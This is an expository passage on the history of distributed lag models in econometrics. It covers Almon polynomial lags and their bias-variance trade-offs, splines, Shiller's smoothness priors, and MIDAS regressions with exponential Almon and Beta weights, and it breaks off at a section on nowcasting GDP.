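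Amemiya and Morimune used this trade-off in 1974 to choose the degree of an Almon polynomial, and Poirier adopted their measure a year later. It concerns the error in the predicted signal $X\hat\beta$, not in the weights themselves:

$$\frac{1}{T}\,E\,\lVert X\hat\beta - X\beta\rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2 r}{T} + \frac{1}{T}\,\beta'\bigl[X'X - X'XP(P'X'XP)^{-1}P'X'X\bigr]\beta$$

The first term is variance and depends only on $r$, the number of parameters (three for a quadratic). The second is squared bias, the part of the true signal that the constructed regressors miss. (Poirier prints the number of lags in place of $r$, a slip that does not affect his comparisons.)

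Raising the degree by one adds $\sigma^2/T$ to the first term, so it helps only if it recovers more signal than that. The best degree therefore depends on the sample size, as does the choice between a curve and free weights. Even if the weights lie on a quartic, a quadratic may be the better choice with 60 quarters of noisy data, while the quartic may be better with 600.

The reported standard errors, including the small ones from the quadratic in the 12-lag example, reflect only the variance. Sims (1973) objected in *Distributed Lags* that exact restrictions such as Almon's are much stronger than anyone's actual beliefs, and that standard errors computed under false restrictions are "of very limited usefulness".

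### A quartic fitted with the wrong degree

In *A Monte Carlo Study of Complex Finite Distributed Lag Structures*, Cohen, Gillingham and Heien (1973) tested whether a researcher could find the right polynomial by looking at the output. They built an artificial investment series from actual US corporate profits and GNP for 65 quarters, from late 1951 to late 1967. Investment depended on current GNP, on profits over 11 quarters with known weights, and on random errors. They drew the errors 100 times at each of two noise levels, chosen to give an $R^2$ of about 0.95 and 0.80.

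In the first experiment, the true weights followed a quartic polynomial. They rose from 0.151 to 0.243 at lag 3, fell to zero at lag 7 and then turned negative. The table gives the low-noise results for three fitted degrees. The error is the sum of squared differences between the true weights and the average estimated weights, after scaling both to sum to one. In the last column, the fitted polynomial also had to be zero at lag 11, one quarter beyond the last lag in the regression.

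| Degree fitted | $R^2$, end free | Error in weights, end free | Error in weights, zero end-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.946 | 0.0224 | 0.0884 |
| 4 (true) | 0.946 | 0.0033 | 0.0007 |
| 6 | 0.950 | 0.0174 | 0.0053 |

The quadratic fitted as well as the quartic, although its weights were badly wrong. It put −0.211 on the last lag, twice the true −0.105. The sixth-degree polynomial had the highest $R^2$, but two unnecessary coefficients would raise $R^2$ by about 0.002 on average in a sample of this size. Differences of a few thousandths are therefore weak evidence about the degree.

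The t ratios were misleading. In the low-noise runs with a zero end-point, the weight at lag 0 had a t ratio of 2.97 under the quadratic, 0.55 under the quartic and 0.38 under the sixth-degree polynomial, yet the quadratic's estimate was twice the true value. Cohen and colleagues explain that t ratios fall as the number of collinear regressors rises, whether or not the degree is right. The usual advice to drop the highest power if its t ratio is low would have removed the $j^4$ term, which belonged in the equation but had a t ratio of 0.18. *Testing the restrictions of the Almon lag technique* (1975) proposed a formal test that saves work by requiring only the unrestricted regression, but any test of this kind has trouble detecting a false restriction when the lags are collinear.

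The error measure in the table doesn't show whether a researcher who chose the quadratic would have been worse off. It compares the true weights with averages over 100 samples, which removes most of the variance, whereas a real researcher has only one sample. The sixth-degree polynomial is unbiased, since every quartic is also a sixth-degree polynomial with two zero coefficients. Its error of 0.0174 is sampling noise that remained after averaging over the 100 samples.

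Cohen and colleagues print weights and t ratios for the low-noise runs with a zero end-point, and these are enough to work out roughly what happens in a single sample. The figures below are sums over the 11 weights, before scaling.

| Degree fitted | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.018 |
| 4 (true) | 0 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |

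So the incorrect quadratic has a mean squared error about a fifth lower than the correct quartic. At the higher noise level, where the error variance is four times as large, the gap should widen, with mean squared errors of about 0.034 for the quadratic and 0.091 for the quartic. The low t ratio on $j^4$ wrongly suggested that the true degree was below four, but it was a fair guide to which degree would give the smaller error.

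Even so, the quadratic is unsafe for some purposes. It missed the hump and the negative tail entirely, and it estimated the total effect of profits at 0.486 when the true figure was 0.383. In the appropriations data, by contrast, different curves had given similar totals.

#### A true end-point restriction that did harm

The true quartic passes through zero at lag 11, so the zero end-point was a correct restriction. It reduced the error in the weights when the degree was 4 or 6, but with the quadratic it made the error four times as large. A quadratic can turn only once, so when the restriction forced it up to zero at lag 11, it could no longer follow the true weights below zero. Its last three weights were slightly positive when they should have been around −0.1.

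Cohen and colleagues also left GNP out of the regression, which increased the error far more than choosing the wrong degree did. With the correct quartic and no end-point constraint, the error in the weights rose from 0.0033 to 0.1281. When GNP was omitted, constraining the end-point to zero helped at every degree, but only moderately.

Almon's own restrictions were of this kind, and set the weights just outside the lag window to zero. Batten and Thornton (1984), in *What do Almon's endpoint constraints constrain?*, stress that these restrictions do not make the first and last weights in the window zero, although many users thought they did. The paper also concludes that the restrictions have no basis in economic theory.

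### Too few lags, or too many

In the second experiment, the true lag weights followed a quadratic over 11 lags. Cohen and colleagues fitted a quadratic each time but varied the number of lags. These are again the low-noise results.

| Lags fitted | $R^2$, end free | Error in weights, end free | Error in weights, zero end-point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.941 | 0.0338 | 0.0344 |
| 11 (true) | 0.942 | 0.0004 | 0.0000 |
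| 15 | 0.938 | 0.0027 | 0.0048 |

Again the fit hardly changed. The weights on the extra lags were far from significant, but so were the last few weights when the length was right, so the t ratios were only weak evidence that the lag length was too long.

Leaving out lags did much more harm than adding them. With seven lags, the estimated weights fell from 0.196 to 0.099 and then climbed back to 0.199 at the last lag, where the true weight was 0.095. The estimates for the last lags included the effect of the missing ones. The weights in the SAS fit to the appropriations data were also still rising at the last lag, which supports the suspicion about that fit.

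At the higher noise level, imposing a zero end-point turned that U shape into a neat hump across the seven weights, with a peak of 0.195 at lag 3. The true weights peak at lag 2 and are nearly flat around it, so the hump was an artefact. When the lag length was right but GNP was missing, the same restriction turned another U shape into almost exactly the true curve. A researcher would have found both results plausible, and nothing in the output showed which one was correct.

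The results for 15 lags illustrate an objection that Schmidt and Waud raised in 1973. A polynomial of degree $p$ has at most $p$ zeros unless it is zero everywhere, so it cannot stay at zero over a stretch of lags. Many users thought it safe to include too many lags because they expected the estimated weights on the extra lags to be zero. In the experiment the last four weights should all have been zero, but the quadratic gave 0.027, 0.015, 0.003 and −0.010. Constraining the end-point to zero used one of the two permitted zeros and nearly doubled the overall error, although the true weight at that lag was zero.

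The errors in the tail are small here, but the polynomial is a single curve, so bending it towards zero at distant lags also changes the weights on recent ones. A higher degree would make the curve more flexible but would also increase the variance of the estimated weights.

Schmidt and Waud's objection concerned the St. Louis Fed's regressions on monetary and fiscal policy. But Thornton and Batten (1985) reexamined the data that Andersen and Jordan had used for the bank's 1968 equation and found that the policy conclusions did not depend on the lag length, the degree or the end-points.

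### Splines: curves that can lie flat

Poirier's answer was to join several low-degree polynomials end to end in a curve called a spline. The points where the pieces meet are its knots. The simplest spline is a chain of straight lines. In a monthly model with knots at lags 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12, the parameters are the five weights at the knots, and the other weights are interpolated between them. The weight at lag 1, for example, is two-thirds of the weight at lag 0 plus one-third of the weight at lag 3. The restriction is still linear, with a new matrix in place of $P$, so OLS can estimate the model.

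A lag curve made of connected straight segments can reach zero and stay there. Researchers can test whether the effect ends within six months by testing whether the weights at months 6, 9 and 12 are all zero. They therefore need only a list of possible end dates, not the exact lag length.

To get a smooth curve, Poirier joined cubic pieces so that their slopes and second derivatives match at the knots. If the second derivative is also zero at both ends, the result is a natural cubic spline. Of all curves with a continuous second derivative that pass through the same values at the knots, it is the smoothest in the sense that it has the smallest integral of the squared second derivative.

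Poirier compared both splines with a cubic Almon lag over 15 sets of weights from earlier studies, at five degrees of persistence in the predictor. All three curves had four parameters and covered lags 0 to 15. The ratio of the signal missed by the spline to that missed by the Almon lag averaged 0.91 for the cubic spline and 0.92 for the linear one. Depending on the set of weights, the cubic spline missed between 57% less and 20% more than the Almon lag. These ratios include only squared bias. The curves have the same number of parameters, so their variance terms are equal, and including them would bring the ratios closer to 1.

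So splines deal with the flat tail but are only modestly better overall. The sets on which the Almon lag did better tended to have a large jump between lag 0 and lag 1. Splines also replace the choice of degree with a choice of knots, and Poirier admits that researchers could try different knots until they get a result they like.

### Smoothness as a penalty

Both kinds of curve forbid every shape outside a small family. Shiller (1973), in *A Distributed Lag Estimator Derived from Smoothness Priors*, proposed to discourage rough weights without forbidding them. A quadratic Almon lag sets all third differences of the weights to zero, and a straight line sets all second differences to zero. Shiller assumed instead that these differences are probably small, and expressed this as a normal prior distribution with mean zero. For second differences, the estimate minimises

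$$\sum_t \Bigl(y_t - \sum_j \beta_j x_{t-j}\Bigr)^2 + \kappa^2 \sum_j \bigl(\beta_j - 2\beta_{j-1} + \beta_{j-2}\bigr)^2$$

where $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the regression error divided by the one that the prior gives to the differences. If $R$ is the matrix that forms the differences, the solution is

$$\hat\beta = (X'X + \kappa^2 R'R)^{-1}X'y$$

With $\kappa = 0$ this is OLS with free weights. As $\kappa$ grows, it approaches an Almon lag of degree one, whose weights lie on a straight line. An ordinary regression program can do the calculation. With 12 lags there are ten second differences, so the researcher adds ten artificial rows to the data. Each row has $\kappa$, $-2\kappa$ and $\kappa$ in the columns for three neighbouring lags, and zero for the target.

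For moderate $\kappa$, the estimated weights can move far from every low-degree polynomial, including a straight line, if they do so gradually. Shiller's *Alternative Prior Representations of Smoothness for Distributed Lag Estimation* (1975) compares the method to a draughtsman's flexible ruler, which can trace any shape without a sharp bend. Where the data are informative, they outweigh the prior, whereas an exact restriction holds however strongly the data contradict it.

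#### The link to ridge regression

Maddala (1974), in *Ridge Estimators for Distributed Lag Models*, showed that this estimator belongs to a larger family,

$$\hat\beta = (X'X + kQ)^{-1}X'y$$

With the identity matrix for $Q$, this is ridge regression, which Hoerl and Kennard had introduced in 1970. It penalises the size of every coefficient. Shiller's method uses $Q = R'R$ and penalises differences between the weights. Maddala added a third choice, $Q = I - P(P'P)^{-1}P'$, which penalises the weights' distance from the nearest Almon polynomial. It penalises jagged and gradual departures of the same size equally.

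Maddala tried them on 60 quarters of appropriations data with lags 0 to 8:

| Lag in quarters | Free weights | Shiller's penalty (second differences) | Maddala's penalty (distance from a quadratic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.073 | 0.133 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.081 | 0.132 | 0.124 |
| 2 | 0.232 | 0.131 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 0.184 | 0.126 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.134 | 0.119 | 0.135 |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| 6 | 0.136 | 0.094 | 0.100 |
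| 7 | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| 8 | 0.069 | 0.064 | 0.042 |
| Sum | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

The totals agree to within 0.002, so the estimates again differ only in timing. Almon's hump remains in the last column, even without end-point restrictions, but disappears under Shiller's penalty. This is probably due more to the penalty's strength than to its form. Maddala set Shiller's $k$ at 729 by a rule of thumb and estimated the other $k$ from the data, obtaining 12. The value of $k$ also depends on the units, so measuring spending in thousands instead of millions would require a different value. Maddala considered the comparison inconclusive.

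Plain ridge regression did badly. In quarterly data on consumption, unrestricted estimation put a weight of 0.71 on the current quarter, whereas ridge with $k = 0.026$ gave all nine lags nearly the same weight, between 0.10 and 0.11. When lags are collinear, shrinking every coefficient towards zero amounts to spreading the total weight evenly among them, which is an implausible pattern. The same choice of what to penalise arises in later work on penalised regression with many predictors.

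### The latest period may not belong on the curve

In the consumption estimates, Shiller's penalty also reduced the weight on the current quarter from 0.71 to 0.28, and the remaining weights declined almost in a straight line to −0.07. With Maddala's penalty, the current-quarter weight was 0.64, but the weight at lag 3 was −0.22. If people spend most of an increase in income at once, a method that penalizes jumps in the weights will spread the estimated response over the following year.

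Sims concluded that smoothness constraints which include lag 0 are "very rarely" reasonable, because economic responses unfold continuously but the data come at intervals. When the predictor is itself smooth, the weight at lag $j$ is roughly an average of the continuous response between $j-1$ and $j+1$. At lag 0, half of that interval lies in the future, where the response is zero, so the estimated weight is only about half the height of the continuous curve. If a response starts at 0.4 and declines to 0.3 one period later, the weights would be about 0.2 and 0.3, rising even though the true response falls.

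Mixed frequencies produce a similar effect. Suppose GDP growth in each month equals the growth of a monthly indicator. Growth between two quarterly averages then depends on the indicator's growth in the latest five months, with weights in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, and zero weight on earlier months.

Sims's other argument casts doubt on smoothness at every lag. When people act on forecasts, the weights in their behaviour reflect their forecasting rules, and the weights in good forecasting rules are often jagged. To forecast quarterly US GNP two quarters ahead from its own past, Sims estimated weights of 1.74, −0.81, −0.38 and 0.28 on the latest four values. As a rule of thumb, the smoother the series, the more these weights oscillate. Shiller accepted the point and confined the case for smoothness to structural relationships, such as the response of spending to a tax cut. A nowcasting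 regression is usually meant to find the combination of past values that predicts best, not to estimate a structural relationship, so the justification for smooth weights has to be that they reduce variance.

Sims therefore wanted almost any study with more than about 30 observations to include long, unrestricted lag estimates as standard, and thought Shiller's method was useful mainly where collinearity made the unrestricted estimates useless. A milder remedy, which adds only one parameter, is to leave the weight at lag 0 free and constrain only the others to a curve, as Poirier did when relating corporate bond yields to short-term interest rates.

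### Penalising the logarithms of the weights

Theory does sometimes imply that none of the weights is negative. Long-term interest rates, for instance, should respond positively to past short-term rates. Shiller estimated this relationship with 24 quarters of lags on US data for 1955 to 1974. Without restrictions, the estimated weights jumped between −0.15 and 0.24. The original smoothness penalty gave a plausible curve but with a negative tail, as did a cubic Almon lag, even with its far end tied to zero.

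Shiller then applied the penalty to the logarithms of the weights, which keeps every weight positive. This also restrains the tail, because a large weight among small ones is a big jump in logarithms. The curve flattened out towards zero on its own. With a loose penalty, the $R^2$ was 0.977, compared with 0.978 for the version with a negative tail. The weights no longer enter the problem linearly, so the estimate needs repeated regressions, about six in this example.

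A very strong penalty again produces an exact curve. If it applies to second differences of the logarithms, the limit is Koyck's geometric decline. If it applies to third differences, the logarithms lie on a quadratic and the weights satisfy

$$\beta_j \propto \exp(\theta_1 j + \theta_2 j^2)$$

Shiller described this as the shape of a normal density or its inverse, and thought such limits more acceptable than a polynomial. MIDAS researchers later called the same function the exponential Almon lag.

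## 2002 to 2007: MIDAS regression with exponential Almon and Beta weights

The curve that Shiller had reached as a limiting case came back into use in finance. Researchers there had thousands of daily returns and wanted to forecast variables measured over a month. Eric Ghysels, Pedro Santa-Clara and Rossen Valkanov began circulating papers on MIDAS regression in 2002. In the notation used so far, their basic equation is

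$$y_t = \alpha + \beta\,B(L^{1/m};\theta)\,x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad B(L^{1/m};\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(\theta)\,L^{(k-1)/m}$$

The fractional lag operator $L^{1/m}$ moves a series back by one $m$th of the target's period. With monthly data and a quarterly target, $L^{1/3}x_t$ is the predictor one month earlier and $L^{3/3}x_t$ is its value one quarter earlier. The sum is a weighted average of the latest $K$ observations. Lags now run from 1 rather than 0 to match the numbering in the weight formulas below.

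The coefficient on each lag is the product $\beta w_k$. Doubling all the weights and halving $\beta$ would leave every product unchanged, so the data alone can't separate $\beta$ from the scale of the weights. Ghysels and colleagues fix this by making the weights sum to one. The slope $\beta$ is then the total effect and $\theta$ describes only its timing, so with a persistent predictor, a MIDAS regression usually estimates $\beta$ precisely and the two parameters in $\theta$ imprecisely.

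### Why not average first, or derive the weights?

*Bayesian MIDAS Penalized Regressions* (2019) describes omitted-variable bias as the risk of averaging the months before running the regression. If the true weights are unequal, the average leaves out part of what drives the target, and the coefficient on the average absorbs some of the missing effect.

A more ambitious alternative is to model everything at the higher frequency and work out which MIDAS regression the model implies. Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov (2006), in *MIDAS Regressions*, call this reverse engineering. It works for GARCH(1,1), a standard model of share-price volatility. If $h_t$ is the variance of the return on day $t$ and $r_t$ is the return, the model is

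$$h_{t+1} = c + a\,r_t^2 + b\,h_t$$

Substituting repeatedly for $h_t$ turns the forecast variance into a constant plus a weighted sum of past squared returns. Forecasts for later days, and so for a whole month, are linear in $h_{t+1}$, so the implied MIDAS weights are $w_k = (1-b)\,b^{k-1}$ at every horizon. This is the same geometric decline as Koyck's. With $b = 0.93$, the latest day gets a weight of 0.07.

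Deriving the weights quickly becomes unwieldy after that. Many researchers think that volatility has a fast component and a slow one, each following its own GARCH(1,1). For that model, with only four high-frequency periods per low-frequency one, Ghysels and colleagues need more than 20 lines to write out the weights. Adding a second predictor, as almost any forecaster of GDP would, makes the derivation impractical. They instead estimate the weights directly as a flexible curve. A misspecified high-frequency model then can't distort the weights, but the curve has no theoretical basis.

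### The cost of seeing the target only once a quarter

Choosing a different weighting curve can't make up for having few observations of the target variable. A monthly GDP series would have three times as many observations as the quarterly one. In *The MIDAS Touch*, Ghysels and colleagues compare a MIDAS regression with one in which both variables are observed at the higher frequency. The MIDAS estimates are generally less efficient because the forecaster can't see how the errors are correlated within the quarter, and so can't filter out that correlation.

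They also prove that the two estimators are asymptotically equivalent if the high-frequency errors are uncorrelated. The theorem scales each estimation error by the square root of the number of observations in its own regression, so the equivalence holds only per observation. With $m = 3$, the variance of a MIDAS coefficient is still three times as large as that of the other estimator.

Correlated errors can increase or reduce the precision lost by using MIDAS instead of a regression with a monthly target. In an example with one coefficient, a target measured at one date, and monthly errors with a correlation of 0.8, both regressions correct for that correlation as far as their data allow. The MIDAS variance is eight times that of the monthly regression if the predictor has no persistence, but only 2.4 times if neighbouring months of the predictor have a correlation of 0.9, because filtering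 removes much of the predictor's variation along with the error. This loss is not a reason to avoid MIDAS when nobody publishes the target monthly, but it explains why the weights remain hard to estimate however often the predictor is published.

If the true relationship runs in continuous time, coarse sampling distorts the estimated lag pattern. Ghysels and colleagues show that this distortion vanishes as the predictor is sampled more finely, even if the target is not. Their proof covers variables measured at a point in time, but GDP adds up activity over a quarter. For such flows, they suggest measuring the target and the predictor over the same span, for instance by regressing quarterly growth on the predictor's three-month growth rates, observed every month.

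### Two curves with two parameters

The exponential Almon lag sets

$$w_k = \frac{\exp(\theta_1 k + \theta_2 k^2)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}\exp(\theta_1 i + \theta_2 i^2)}$$

The exponential makes every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights sum to one. The polynomial in $k$ usually has two terms but can have more.

The Beta lag borrows the shape of the Beta density from statistics, with the lag number measured as a fraction of the window:

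$$w_k = \frac{f(k/K)}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(i/K)}, \qquad f(u) = u^{\theta_1-1}(1-u)^{\theta_2-1}$$

The density also has a constant in front, which cancels. *The MIDAS Touch* credits this curve to the group's work on volatility forecasting, which appeared as Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2004), *Predicting Volatility*.

With four lags, both calculations fit in a small table, using exponential Almon parameters of 0 and −0.1 and Beta parameters of 1 and 3.

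| Lag $k$ | $\exp(-0.1k^2)$ | Exponential Almon weight | $(1-k/4)^2$ | Beta weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.41 | 0.5625 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.670 | 0.31 | 0.2500 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.407 | 0.19 | 0.0625 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.202 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 2.184 | 1 | 0.875 | 1 |

Suppose a monthly indicator grew by 0.8% in the latest month and by 0.2%, −0.4% and 0.3% in the three months before, most recent first. Its average growth is 0.35% with exponential Almon weights, 0.54% with Beta weights and 0.23% with equal weights. The regression multiplies the chosen average by $\beta$ and adds the intercept.

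#### Equal, declining and hump-shaped weights

The ratio of neighbouring weights shows how the exponential curve behaves:

$$\ln\frac{w_{k+1}}{w_k} = \theta_1 + \theta_2(2k+1)$$

If both parameters are zero, all weights are equal. If only $\theta_2$ is zero, the weights are geometric, so the curve includes the GARCH(1,1) weights as a special case. If $\theta_2$ is negative, the weights eventually fall, but they fall from the first lag only if $\theta_1 + 3\theta_2$ is also negative. Otherwise they rise to a peak near $k = -\theta_1/(2\theta_2)$ first.

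Ghysels and colleagues say that $\theta_2 \le 0$ guarantees declining weights, but their own example of hump-shaped weights contradicts this. They also recommend keeping every $\theta$ at or below zero for numerical stability, which would rule out humps.

The Beta lag gives equal weights when $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 1$. When $\theta_1 = 1$ and $\theta_2 > 1$, the weights decline, and they decline faster for larger $\theta_2$. The weights can form a hump only when both parameters are above 1. The next table shows the total weight on the latest 22 days, about a month of trading, using the paper's illustrative values for a year of 252 daily lags.

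| Shape | Exponential Almon $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ | Weight on latest 22 days | Beta $(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ | Weight on latest 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (0, 0) | 9% | (1, 1) | 9% |
| Slow decline | (0.0007, −0.0001) | 24% | (1, 4) | 31% |
| Fast decline | (0.006, −0.0005) | 47% | (1, 20) | 84% |
| Hump | (0.03, −0.0007) | 38% | (1.6, 7.5) | 27% |

Both humps peak at about 21 days. The two "declining" exponential curves are technically humps too, with peaks at three to four days and at six days, but this is hard to see on a graph.

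The last weight in the four-lag Beta example is zero because the formula gives the last lag no weight whenever $\theta_2$ is above 1, so a window of $K$ lags effectively uses only $K-1$. The econometrics program gretl offers a second version with an extra parameter that lets the last weight differ from zero. Programs also differ in where the window starts. The R package midasr, which Ghysels, Kvedaras and Zemlys (2016) describe in *Mixed Frequency Data Sampling Regression Models*, spaces the lags from almost 0 to 1 instead of from $1/K$ to 1. Declining curves come out the same, but a hump-shaped curve then puts almost no weight on the latest observation, which a nowcaster would rarely want.

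### Almon's name on someone else's curve

The exponential form goes back to Lütkepohl's *A model for non-negative and non-positive distributed lag functions* (1981), which Ghysels, Sinko and Valkanov do not cite. They named the form for its relation to the Almon lag, and referred readers to Almon and to a 1985 econometrics textbook that Lütkepohl co-wrote. The name has since misled people. For example, *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* (2022) cites Almon's 1965 article for details of the exponential weights, but the article does not contain them.

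In exponential Almon weighting, the logarithm of the weight is a polynomial in the lag number, whereas in Almon's original method the weight itself is the polynomial. Because the unknown parameters are now inside an exponential, it is impossible to compute Almon's constructed regressors, which EViews' *User's Guide* describes for its ordinary Almon option.

The exponential Almon lag has a slope and two shape parameters, so it has as many parameters as a quadratic Almon lag, which has three coefficients. Its advantage is that, with a negative $\theta_2$, the weights approach zero and stay close to it. This meets Schmidt and Waud's objection to polynomials, because a long lag window no longer distorts the weights on recent lags, but it also means accepting a form whose weights can never change sign.

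### Why one sign suited volatility

The first application needed weights of one sign. According to a theory of Robert Merton's, investors should expect higher returns from the stock market when its variance is higher. Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2004), in *There Is a Risk-Return Tradeoff After All*, estimated next month's variance from the past 252 daily returns,

$$V_t = 22\sum_{k=1}^{252} w_k\,r_{t-k+1}^2$$

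where $t$ counts days and 22 converts a daily variance to a monthly one. They then assumed that next month's return is normal with mean $\mu + \gamma V_t$ and variance $V_t$, and chose all four parameters by maximum likelihood.

A negative weight in this calculation could make the estimated variance negative, leaving the likelihood undefined. Suppose the weight on one day is −0.02, and the market fell 5% that day and moved by about 0.5% on each of the others. In squared percentage points, that day contributes $22 \times (-0.02) \times 25 = -11$ and the others contribute about 5.6 in total, so the estimated variance is about −5.4.

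The paper reported a significant $\gamma$ of 2.6 for 1928 to 2000, but Hedegaard and Hodrick (2013), in *Estimating the Conditional CAPM with Overlapping Data Inference*, could not reproduce it. They contacted Ghysels and his co-authors, and the cause turned out to be an error in the computer code, which is not evidence against the weight formula. But when Hedegaard and Hodrick estimated the exponential curve themselves, $\theta_2$ was often indistinguishable from zero and sometimes positive, in which case the weights don't decay toward zero. They switched to a Beta lag with $\theta_1$ fixed at 1, leaving one shape parameter.

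#### What the restriction excludes

In applications other than volatility forecasting, there is often no reason for all the weights to share a sign. The slope can be negative, so the restriction only rules out sign changes across lags, such as the negative tail in the quartic that Cohen and colleagues simulated or the alternating weights in Sims's forecasts of GNP.

The loss of fit can be severe even for a persistent predictor. Suppose the target responds to the latest monthly change in an indicator, so that the true coefficients are 1 and −1. Because they sum to zero, no normalised curve can represent them. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.9, the best set of weights with a single sign captures only 5% of the signal's variance. Collinearity does not make wrong weights harmless here, because the signal is itself a difference between similar values.

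A forecaster who suspects that the weights change sign across lags can use the monthly change as the predictor instead of the level, so that the weights have one sign again. Another option is to include the same predictor twice with separate weight curves. Ghysels and colleagues combine a declining Beta lag with a hump-shaped one to get richer shapes, and if the two slopes have opposite signs, the combined weights can cross zero. Adding the second curve raises the number of parameters from three to six.

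### Estimation by numerical search

Nonlinear least squares (NLS) chooses the parameters that minimise

$$S(\alpha,\beta,\theta) = \sum_t \Bigl(y_t - \alpha - \beta\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(\theta)\,x_{t-(k-1)/m}\Bigr)^2$$

The computer starts from a trial $\theta$, calculates the weights, forms the weighted average of the predictor for each quarter, and adds up the squared errors. It then adjusts the parameters to reduce this sum and stops when no small change reduces it further. For a given $\theta$, an ordinary regression of the target on the weighted average gives the best $\alpha$ and $\beta$. *Estimation of MIDAS Regressions with Errors-in-the-Variables* (2026) still relies on this property, and later work on Beta weights uses it to replace most of the search.

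If the assumed curve is right, NLS estimates are consistent and approximately normal in large samples, as in other nonlinear regressions. In practice, the minimum of the sum of squares can be hard to find because, as *Reservoir Computing for Macroeconomic Forecasting with Mixed Frequency Data* points out, the function is not convex in the parameters. It can have several local minima, and a search that starts near the wrong one may stop there.

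Starting values therefore matter. The sample script for gretl starts the exponential Almon lag at (0, 0), which weights all lags equally, and the Beta lag at (1, 5), which makes the weights decline fairly quickly. One of midasr's algorithms is known to be sensitive to its starting values, so Ghysels and colleagues suggest running the slower Nelder-Mead method first and starting that algorithm from the result.

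The demonstration uses 250 simulated observations, with two predictors and seven parameters. Nelder-Mead hit its iteration limit after 502 evaluations of the sum of squares, even though it started from the true shape parameters. Its estimates still agreed with those of the default method to about two decimal places. Estimates that come with a convergence warning may therefore be accurate, but the warning is a reason to try other starting values.

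Large lag numbers can also cause numerical overflow. At 252 daily lags, $k^2$ is 63,504. If $\theta_2$ reaches 0.012 during the search, the last numerator is $e^{762}$, which is too large for ordinary computer arithmetic. The Beta lag avoids this by measuring lags as fractions of the window.

The two curves fit about equally well. When Ghysels and colleagues used both to relate returns on the Dow Jones index to past volatility, the average absolute errors were the same. They thought the Beta lag might suit short horizons and the exponential lag longer ones, but did not consider the differences spectacular.

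### Do the data choose the lag length?

With these curves, researchers don't have to choose between, say, 66 and 67 daily lags. Ghysels and colleagues argue that researchers can include a long window and let the estimated rate of decline determine how many lags matter, which makes lag selection "purely data driven".

This is closer to true for the exponential curve than for the Beta. If the four-lag window above grows to eight lags while the parameters stay the same, the first exponential weight falls only from 0.41 to 0.39. The first Beta weight falls from 0.64 to 0.35, because the curve stretches to fill the window. Undoing the stretching requires re-estimating the Beta parameters, since the same $\theta$ produces a different rate of decay in each window.

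Even with the exponential curve, the length of the lag window matters if the estimated $\theta_2$ is close to zero or positive, as it was for Hedegaard and Hodrick. They report that the number of lags affected their estimate of $\gamma$, but very little beyond 300 days.

Reliable estimates of the weights also require data with enough signal. In the Dow Jones regressions, which explained only 1% to 4% of the variation in returns, the estimated weights on daily absolute returns were erratic. At horizons of one, two and four weeks, practically all the weight fell on the latest five days, but at three weeks, 99.8% of it fell on days 6 to 20. The three-week result is hard to believe, because it implies that investors largely ignore the latest week's volatility at that horizon alone.

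The same paper forecast the volatility of Alcoa and Microsoft shares from past volatility. The regressions explained between 30% and 67% of the variation, and the estimated curves were similar whichever measure of volatility was the predictor. Quarterly GDP growth, with a hundred observations and a moderately informative indicator, lies somewhere between these cases.

### When the slope is zero, the weights mean nothing

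The problem behind the erratic curves is worst when the predictor has no effect. If $\beta = 0$, the weighted average drops out of the equation and every $\theta$ fits equally well, so $\theta$ is unidentified under the null hypothesis of no effect.

This invalidates the ordinary t test of the slope. If the weights were known in advance, the forecaster could run OLS on the weighted average, and the squared t ratio would exceed 3.84 in 5% of large samples when there is no effect. But NLS chooses the weights that fit best. With ten unrelated weighted averages, the chance that at least one passes the 5% test is 40%. Averages of the same series are related, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

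Ghysels and colleagues cite two remedies. Davies proposed in 1977 to calculate the test statistic for every $\theta$ in a bounded range, take the largest, and compare it with a stricter threshold. His threshold is conservative, so the test may miss real effects. Hansen's 1996 method simulates the distribution of the largest statistic and should be less conservative.

The problem does not arise for every test. If the slope is clearly different from zero, a forecaster can test whether $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are both zero, which would make a plain average sufficient. midasr includes such a test and can also compare the fitted curve with unrestricted OLS coefficients if there are enough observations to estimate them. In the original risk-return model, the weights also determined the variance of returns, so they remained identified even if $\gamma$ was zero.

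#### Step functions

A simpler solution is to give up smoothness and let the weights form steps. Building on a volatility model that Corsi proposed in 2003, Forsberg and Ghysels introduced this version in 2004. The regressors are sums of the latest $K_1$, $K_2$, and so on up to $K_M$ observations:

$$y_t = \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{M} b_i\,X_t(K_i) + \varepsilon_t, \qquad X_t(K_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K_i} x_{t-(k-1)/m}$$

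With daily data, the sums might cover 5, 22 and 66 days. The latest five days appear in all three sums, so each has a coefficient of $b_1+b_2+b_3$. Days 6 to 22 each have $b_2+b_3$, and days 23 to 66 each have $b_3$. Three parameters describe 66 lags, the weights can have any sign, and OLS estimates the parameters without starting values. All parameters remain identified when every $b_i$ is zero, so an ordinary joint test can be used to check whether the predictor matters.

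With monthly data and sums over 3 and 12 months, the regression contains the traditional quarterly average as the case $b_2 = 0$, so a t test can compare the two. But the researcher has to choose where the steps fall, much as Poirier had to place the knots of a spline, and the weight may jump between day 5 and day 6 for no economic reason. Adding steps makes the jumps smaller but also adds parameters, which the method was meant to limit.

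## 2008 to 2013: MIDAS is applied to nowcasting GDP

The volatility forecasters had every daily return up to the day of the forecast. Someone nowcasting GDP has monthly series that end in different months, and the latest GDP figure may be two quarters old. GDP growth is also correlated with its own past values, which the basic MIDAS regression does not include. Between 2008 and 2013, researchers adapted the regression to these conditions and compared it with the methods that central banks already used.

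### Adding past GDP growth

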